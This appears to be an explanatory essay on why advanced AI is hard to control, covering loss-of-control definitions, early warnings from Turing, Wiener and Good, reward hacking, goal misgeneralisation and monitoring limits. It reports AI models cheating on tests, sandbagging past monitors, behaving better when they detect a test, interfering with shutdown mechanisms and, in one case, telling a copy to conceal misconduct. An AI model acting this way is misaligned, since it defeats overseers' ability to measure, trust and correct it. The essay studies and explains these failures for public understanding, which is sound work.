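# Explaining to the public why advanced AI is hard to control

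## What the claim says and what its words mean

A number of AI researchers, including some of the most cited, believe that advanced AI is hard to control. They mean that nobody yet knows how to make sure a very capable AI system will do what people intend and let them correct it, and that the work of making such systems more capable may be hard to stop. "Control" has its ordinary meaning here, which is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system. Other researchers think the claim is exaggerated or confused.

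Part of the quarrel comes from treating the claim as one thing. It contains five statements, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Developers train these systems and do not write their behaviour out as rules.
2. Developers cannot fully check what a system has learned to pursue.
3. A capable system can have reasons to avoid correction.
4. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems.
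5. Companies and states find it hard to stop.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers train their systems, since that just describes the engineering. The statement that they cannot check the result depends on current methods, and a better way of inspecting a system could make it false. The statement that a system could have reasons to avoid correction needs the most careful explanation, because "reasons" suggests a mind with grievances. It requires only that a system which chooses its steps by how well they serve a task will tend to choose steps that keep it running, because it cannot finish the task once someone has switched it off. The share of AI research that AI does can be measured. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, says Claude leads about 26 percent of its research and development work. Stopping development is difficult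 because of rivalry between companies and between states, so it could be difficult even for a technology that people controlled well.

### Training, weights and agents

Most people know AI as a chatbot that answers the questions they type. The chatbot runs on a model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn the text so far into the next piece of text. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat describes the model as a network of connected units, loosely based on brain cells, in which each weight is the strength of a connection.

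A model's weights start out random, and its output is gibberish. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training score whole answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes the kind of scoring behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The model attempts a problem whose answer a computer can check, and when the answer is right, training makes that kind of text more likely in future.

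Developers write the training program, choose the text and decide what earns a good score, but they do not write the rule by which the model answers a particular question, and they have no list of such rules to consult afterwards. They also influence the model's behaviour by giving it written instructions before a conversation begins, adding filters and rewarding answers in the manner they want. But an instruction such as "never recommend a dose" is only as reliable as training has made the model at following instructions, whereas a line of ordinary code that blocked the dose would work every time.

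Weights are also a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A company that shuts down its own servers stops only its own copies.

An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. A chatbot produces an answer and then waits, so a wrong answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. In an agent, a surrounding program treats the model's output as an instruction (open this page, run this code, send this message) and carries it out. It then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction. This loop may run for minutes or days, and a wrong step has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, also says that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

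### Control, alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Control is the ability to correct or stop the system. Either can fail without the other, though the two are easily confused. If a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, alignment has failed. The programmer still has control if they notice, stop the agent and restore the files. Now suppose a firm hands its purchasing over to software that does the job well, and after some years nobody at the firm knows how to do it by hand. The firm is then less able to correct or stop the software, even though the software is doing what the firm wants.

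Loss of control is a stronger term than either, and official definitions of it differ. In the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report's 2025 edition required only that there be no clear path to regaining control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording because it limits the term to catastrophes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents alongside the 2025 wording, applies the term much earlier, when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

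If a developer finds that a model ignores the stop command one time in fifty, but cutting the power still works, this is already a loss-of-control risk under the EU wording, while under the 2026 report's wording no loss of control has happened yet. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, reviewed the literature and found the same spread. Some definitions include failures that already happen in current systems, and others cover only highly advanced or even superintelligent AI (AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). The organisation proposes replacing the single term with three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A newspaper sentence such as "the AI escaped control" could refer to any of the three, so a careful writer adds what people could still do at the time.

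People can also lose control of AI without a machine rebelling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes scenarios in which people passively cede control from those in which AI systems actively undermine it. It adds that people could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. The purchasing software is a small example of people passively ceding control.

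### "Hard" and "impossible", today and later

Advanced AI is "hard to control" in the sense that known methods may fail and give no assurance that they will work. Nothing in the five statements implies that it is "impossible to control", which would mean that no method could ever work. Popular accounts easily move from the first claim to the second. Barrat correctly explains that nobody can follow what happens between a network's input and its output, but then concludes that such systems "can never be truly and verifiably" safe. Ignorance about present networks cannot establish that claim, because it covers every future method of inspection. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more careful in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but worried that they would do so only long after the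 machine had finished its task.

The word "impossible" belongs in the definition of loss of control, where it refers to regaining control, not to preventing the loss. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, even a situation that nobody can reverse need not end in extinction or catastrophe.

The claim can also shift between current and future AI systems. Most of what alarms people about AI concerns future systems, but most of the evidence comes from current ones. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, at levels too low to cause loss of control. That was before July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, reports that today's systems do use limited control-undermining abilities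 in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. It would be consistent with all of this to say that some of today's AI systems have worked around human oversight in limited ways, and that nobody has shown that any of them could escape control permanently.

Public writing often doesn't clearly separate what AI does now from what it might do later. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah's opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian opens by saying that AI companies are edging towards recursive self-improvement and that systems might "escape meaningful human control". He then describes what current models do (converse, operate software, break goals into tasks) and moves on to a system that rewrites its own architecture. He marks the future parts with "could" and "would", and mentions that sceptics find current models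 unreliable. A hurried reader will still confuse the chatbot on their phone with the system described in the last paragraph.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Whether it has begun can depend on the exact definition. Scribner defines it as happening without human guidance, and so concludes that it "isn't here yet". Someone whose definition allows people to keep choosing the goals and checking the results could look at the same companies and say that it has begun. An intelligence explosion is a further step, in which the process keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability.

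### Turing, Wiener and Good

These worries predate advanced AI. In May and June 1951, the BBC broadcast talks by five British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes how three of them responded to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree agreed with her. Max Newman had reservations, because even a fairly short program could run in ways its author could not predict. Alan Turing rejected the remark as people usually take it, saying that a machine does carry out its orders, but the people who give them need not know what the consequences will be. "It only does what we tell it" is still the most common reply to the claim that advanced AI is hard to control, and Turing's argument is still a good answer to it.

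*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage from the same talk in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not say that this would fail, but he said that people would still feel greatly humbled. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) excerpts a much stronger text, also from 1951, in which Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

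Wiener supplied the argument about purpose. His best-known sentence is a warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who quote it tend to leave out its condition, which is that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in once they have started it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. In another, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, programs that learned to play checkers could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener took this to mean that the programs had already escaped their makers' "completely effective control". He thought people could lose control of a machine that does not resist them, because they may not know until too late when to turn it off. He came closer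 to the idea of resistance in a passage on slavery, where he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He first stated it in a 1959 report, which Stafforini includes in a collection of quotations. Good argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing was therefore to give them the aim of serving people. His better-known version is in Good (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that such a machine could design even better machines. People would then never have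 to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Popular quotations often drop that condition, as Barrat complains. The page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, ends the sentence at "need ever make", while Scribner quotes it whole. The cut makes the claim unconditional and removes the part about control. Good did not assume that people would know how to keep such a machine in check, and expected that they would have to ask it. He still favored building one, and begins his paper by saying that human survival depends on it. But in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good wrote that "survival" should perhaps read "extinction", and that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines taking over.

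### Who holds the claim and who rejects which part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the claim in its strongest form. They accept all five statements and think "hard" is too mild a word for controlling a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear. Yudkowsky has long held this position. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to invent the training methods that companies now use, also hold the claim strongly but are less certain about the outcome. Both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

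The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a weaker form of the claim. Bengio chairs the report, but its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. Those views differ, as Hinton and Arvind Narayanan are both senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. The report accepts that checking is difficult and says it has become harder as models more often distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that experts disagree widely about loss of control. It treats AI speeding up AI research as one plausible course to 2030 and a slowdown or plateau as another. It recommends no particular policy, including on stopping.

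Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and calls it a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" (quoted by the blogger ayjay in *Arvind Narayanan & Sayash Kapoor*). They think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough (summarized in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025), and they expect AI to change society gradually. They do not deny that training produces systems their makers do not fully understand. They reply that monitoring things and limiting what they can reach lets people keep control of many things they do not fully understand.

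Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects it for other reasons. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and does not come with intelligence. He also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He agrees, though, that current language models are hard to control, and sees this as a reason to build a different kind of AI.

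| Statement | Who disputes it, and how |
|---|---|
| Developers train these systems and do not write their behaviour | None of these people |
| Developers cannot fully check what a system has learned to pursue | Narayanan and Kapoor deny that control depends on it; LeCun expects other designs to remove the problem |
| A capable system can have reasons to avoid correction | LeCun denies that it follows from intelligence; Narayanan and Kapoor consider it speculative; Bengio and colleagues report divided opinion on loss of control |
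| AI does a growing share of AI research | Salvaggio grants the gains in coding and doubts that they amount to self-improvement; LeCun doubts that language models lead to human-level AI at all |
| Companies and states find it hard to stop | None of them outright; Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun see no need to stop |

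## Why a trained system is hard to steer and to check

A trained system can pick up behaviour that nobody wrote down, so it is misleading to say that "it only does what it is programmed to do". OpenAI's models recently gave a harmless example when they began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The score for that style happened to favour answers with creature metaphors, and nobody had noticed. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused text written by its models in later training.

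So a good short answer to the objection is that people program the training, which then produces the behaviour. The case also counts against the gloomiest accounts of AI, because OpenAI found the cause, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training text. But this took some months, and GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the developers gave that model a written instruction to keep the creatures out of its coding work.

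It is harder to notice that a system has learned to pass a test without doing the task, or has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one, than to spot an obvious quirk in its output.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture. Suppose a model in training writes programs, and its score is the percentage of tests that each program passes. A program that attempts the task properly passes 90 percent. A program that copies the expected answers from the test file passes 100 percent, but scores 0 if a checker catches it. If the checker catches 5 percent of cheating programs, cheating scores 95 on average, and if it catches 20 percent, cheating scores 80. Cheating scores higher whenever the chance of getting caught is under 10 percent. Training shifts the model's weights towards whatever scored higher, so with a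 checker that catches only 5 percent, the model would learn to cheat, even without any dishonest intent.

The 10 percent threshold comes from the gap between the honest score and full marks, so it rises with the difficulty of the task. If an honest program passes only half the tests, cheating scores higher on average until the checker catches half the cheats. Gui (2026) observed a pattern of this kind in *Coding or Cheating?*. Nearly every coding model in the study looked at least once for an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems and rarely on easy ones, even though Gui had removed the solutions beforehand. Gui considers this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that leaked the answers, not a sign of intelligence. Heavier penalties help somewhat. Scoring a caught cheat −100 instead of 0 lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 5.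 But the cheats that the checker misses still earn full marks, so the training also favours cheating that is hard to detect.

This can make it difficult even to say how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not the time for which the model can keep running. METR speaks of cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids, and it detected more of this in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol's interim submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted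 hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

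Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* converts the last figure into nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A reporter who gives only one of them has chosen a rule for counting cheats without saying so. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, and says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

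Telling AI agents not to cheat reduced cheating only slightly in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven agents small data-analysis tasks containing optional shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to predict a number for each record, and each record had a label for its source, such as a particular user or device. Because the same sources appeared in the training data and the visible test, an agent could look up a source's earlier numbers instead of learning the underlying pattern. This shortcut raised its score on the visible test but failed on a hidden test with new sources. Across all tasks, 57.1 percent of runs ended in reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

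These tasks were artificial, and the agents ignored the shortcut in 42.9 percent of runs. Reward hacking also varies so much between models and tests that a sceptic can reasonably call it an engineering fault that better training will remove. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a loophole, while the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, did so in 13.9 percent of cases. Prasad and colleagues recorded 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the next version of Opus. The two benchmarks use different tasks with different opportunities to cheat, so these figures don't show that the newer model is worse, and quoting a single cheating rate for "AI" would be misleading.

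*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a proof by Skalse and colleagues that gives reason to doubt that a perfect score will ever solve the problem completely. A score is unhackable if raising it can never make things worse by the standard people care about. If the system may behave in any way, including at random, a score that ranks behaviour differently from that standard can be unhackable only in the trivial case where the score or the standard rates all behaviour the same. Useful unhackable scores exist when the system has only a limited set of ways to behave. The proof is therefore a reason to give a system narrow tasks, but it does not predict how often real systems will cheat.

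A writer could safely say that AI systems trained to score well sometimes find ways to get the score without doing the work, and that telling them not to doesn't reliably stop them.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Even if the developers get the score exactly right, the system can learn the wrong goal if that goal earned the same score as the intended one throughout training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a badly specified goal, and adds that one system can have both.

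The best-known example comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The points had been awarded correctly, but during training "go right" had earned just as many as "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem in 89 percent of trials.

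In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced a similar failure in a language model without further training. They showed the model ten worked examples of sums with two unknown letters, in which the computer asks for the value of each letter and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" It had picked up the rule of asking the user something before answering. They define a system as having a goal if its behaviour fits the pursuit of that goal, so a writer can say that a system "learned the wrong goal" without claiming that it wants anything.

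Unlike an ordinary incompetent system, one that fails in this way can be skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and scored about zero. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully and kept losing points. More ability would not have helped it, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that better planning can make matters worse if it serves the wrong goal.

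Researchers have more recently looked for the same thing in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and it learned to choose answers by their position. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues prepared two sets of questions that were identical except for their labels, A and B. They also prepared a model that responded about half the time as "Alice", who answers A questions and refuses B questions, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A and fell from 40 percent to zero on B, because training had selected Alice. The model had not lost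 the knowledge it needed for B, since the questions were the same. The researchers planted this flaw themselves to show that such a failure is possible, not how it would arise naturally.

The best evidence about a commercial developer's training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. It tested whether a model learns to do what its developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards, which usually look the same during training. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained both on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other read the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is siding with the grader over OpenAI's leadership.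 The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive points in a training run, and the later versions sided with the grader more. Whether a late version broke a promise to its supervisor also depended heavily on which behaviour it had learned to expect a reward for. In a separate example, a late version of a model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray note saying that the grader rewarded even ones.

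The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so these results do not describe the product people use. They suggest what the rest of the training has to correct.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which a small amount of further training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful advice, made a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

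People who think this problem is manageable can point to the original coin experiment. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Language models also train on far more varied material than that agent did. However, the researchers knew to vary the coin's position only because they had already identified it as the problem, and nobody has a list of the coincidences in a chatbot's training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that needs less foresight, concentrating training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The method helps but does not yet prevent the failure in every case.

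Communicators can tell the public that a system may do everything right in training and still have learned something slightly different from what its developers intended, and the difference may appear only when circumstances change.

### Limits of inspection and testing

Developers could tolerate both problems if they could reliably detect them. One approach is to look inside the model. Researchers can read every weight and every number the model computes, but they cannot say what most of those numbers mean. They have had some success detecting particular patterns, or altering them to see how the output changes. Anthropic reports that its researchers' agents adjusted the internal patterns associated with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic detector that found signs that a model was aware of its grader in about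 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Such a detector can find only what somebody thought to look for. Nobody can yet extract a complete and trustworthy list of the goals a large model has learned.

Another approach is to test what the model does, but tests cover only the situations that somebody sets up, and a model can do well on them for reasons unrelated to safety. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models in small puzzles with a visible score and a hidden safety aim. Some behaviour that looked safe happened because a model had misunderstood the puzzle.

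Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes showed signs of recognising that their conduct was being tested, and behaved better when they did. Barzdukas and colleagues write that there is now extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward will also get good marks on safety tests, so good marks do not distinguish it from a model that will behave well when nobody is grading.

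METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's methods would also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Writers should use this argument carefully. On its own, it makes both good and bad behaviour bad news, and readers are right to distrust a claim that no result could count against. METR avoids this problem by saying that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help to settle the matter. It also gives specific reasons for concern, including incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

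Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can reveal things that the answer leaves out. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling* cites a 2026 study by Young in which models received misleading hints. When a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases and only in its answer in 0.5 percent.

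But nothing guarantees that the written steps will stay complete or readable. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and less often includes incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An honest account needs both findings so that readers learn that one way of spotting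 misbehaviour has become less reliable, without concluding that the model behaves worse.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a design called a looped transformer. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other developers might take the technique further until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning steps.

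Medicine supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that control does not require full understanding. Doctors prescribe medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. This is a good objection to the claim that developers must understand a system completely before they can control it. It is a weaker argument for relying on tests, because a pill has the same effect in a trial as it does at home, while an AI system that can recognise a trial may behave differently during one. There is also direct evidence that monitoring can work. An earlier Anthropic study, summarized on the company's Alignment Science Blog, investigated whether language models could reason about malicious tasks without detection, and found that monitoring both the reasoning and the output prevented this in the models of the time.

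All this supports saying that developers can check how a system behaves in the tests they think of, but cannot yet confirm that it will behave the same way everywhere else.

### Reasons to avoid being switched off

The three problems so far concern ordinary faults in training, while the argument about shutdown is more theoretical. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, since a system cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and a program that trades shares both need to keep running to achieve their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence.

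Suppose a system must choose between shutting down, which has one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one requires staying on three times out of four, so the best plan avoids shutdown for three quarters of the possible goals. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the figure would be 99 percent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for a class of simplified decision problems.

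The theorem assumes optimal policies, meaning plans that achieve as much as possible for a given goal, and goals drawn at random. Neither condition holds for trained systems. The theorem shows that staying in operation is useful for a wide range of goals, but not how likely a real system is to resist being switched off. Writers who say mathematicians have proved that AI will seek power leave out both conditions.

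Not every goal-directed system has a reason to resist being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with the off-switch game. A machine that aims at what its owner wants is considering an action, but it doesn't know whether the owner would want it. It can act at once, or it can wait and let the owner either allow the action or switch the machine off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits, an owner who never makes mistakes will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting therefore yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the machine does better by letting the owner keep the ability to switch it off.

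Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. The owner then allows the good action with probability 1 − e and lets the bad one through with probability e. Waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of waiting is above 2 only while e, the owner's error rate, is below 0.4. Waiting is still better if the owner is wrong a quarter of the time (3.5 against 2), but worse if the owner is wrong half the time (1 against 2).

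The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the machine would do harm by acting at once. The two are equal whenever the possible benefit and harm are equally large, so in such cases the machine should wait only if the owner is wrong less often than the machine would be. If the machine is 95 percent sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the owner errs less than 5 percent of the time. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by waiting. In this game the machine accepts correction because it is unsure what people want, but it relies on its own estimate of how sure it should be, so a machine with too much confidence will ignore an owner who knows better.

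The game suggests a way to design systems that accept correction, but developers do not build current language models to make this calculation. In laboratory experiments, some of these models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a task. How often they did so depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

Many AI researchers do not know the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 percent had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence". (In the abstract, Field reports that only 21 percent had heard of it, which does not match the paper's own table.) Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35 percent agreed that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly. Only about one in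 ten of the people Field contacted replied, so these figures may not represent AI experts in general. Whether people could switch off a widely used system in practice is also a separate question from whether the system would have a reason to prevent it.

The best objection is that the argument assumes a system that pursues a goal consistently over time, and it is unclear how far language models do this. In Field's survey, 37 percent of respondents expected future AI to consist of tools without goals of their own. Developers can also train a system to stop when someone tells it to, but this relies on training to instil exactly the intended goal. *The Veto Variable* points out that a system has an incentive to avoid human interference with whatever goal it has actually acquired, even an ordinary one.

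Public explanations should therefore be worded modestly. A system that chooses its steps by how well they serve a task can have a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody gave it one. Researchers do not know how strongly this applies to the systems people use today.

### Evidence that steering works

Older warnings about AI often feature a machine that takes its instructions too literally, as in Wiener's bottle factory example. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and are usually good at working out what people mean. A current chatbot asked to plan for maximum bottle production will probably mention the danger of unsold stock. It is therefore now a poor explanation of the problem to say that the machine cannot understand our wishes.

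A model that understands an instruction may not follow it. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, most agents' own records showed that they had recognised the problem with a shortcut but used it anyway. For six of the seven agents, the records showed this recognition in 88 to 100 percent of the runs that both automated judges classed as reward hacking.

A model's grasp of language does give developers more ways to steer it. In a method called inoculation prompting, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests but added instructions that asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat in general, presumably because the examples now taught it to follow instructions. OpenAI has found that good behaviour can spread in the same way as goblins. The Decoder reports that small amounts of training on beneficial traits improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations, including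 some on subjects the training had not covered.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It examines whether AI agents can do some of the work of alignment research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single processor, looked at the score and started again. They worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, mostly in small models. A separate program hid some of the tests from the agents and rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability.

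The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic's own summary, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between each model's original score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods also beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers, although each researcher had only one attempt and the agents could revise their methods repeatedly.

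In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72 percent.

These results contradict the claim that nobody knows how to steer AI systems at all. But they do not show that the agents eliminated the failures, so a headline that says AI has "solved" alignment would be wrong. Chen and colleagues measured success with benchmarks and automated audits, which have the weaknesses of any test, and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers also found and excluded 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by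 chance.

The agents could make progress because the failures were also "well-characterized", the term used in the title. Somebody had already identified each failure and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, and that their agents would then have no score to improve.

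## How AI could speed up its own improvement

The agents in that experiment were making models safer, but companies use the same kind of agent to make models more capable. People who say that AI has started to improve itself usually mean this work. At a company such as Anthropic, it looks more like ordinary research with a great deal of automated help than like a program rewriting its own code.

Suppose a researcher thinks a different mixture of training text would produce a better model. She asks an AI agent to write the code for a small trial. The agent starts the trial, watches for errors and summarises the results, and she decides whether to test the idea in a larger trial. Ideas that pass these trials are used to train the next big model, a process that can occupy a data centre for months. When that model is ready, it replaces the old one as her assistant.

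The old model's weights do not change during this process. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. At present the best answer is the company, meaning its staff, its computers and a series of models that each help build the next. "AI helps people build better AI" is therefore more accurate than "AI is improving itself".

### One term with three meanings

AI companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that some count any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others count only AI that improves models with full autonomy. RSI is not new under the broad definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that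 create the next.

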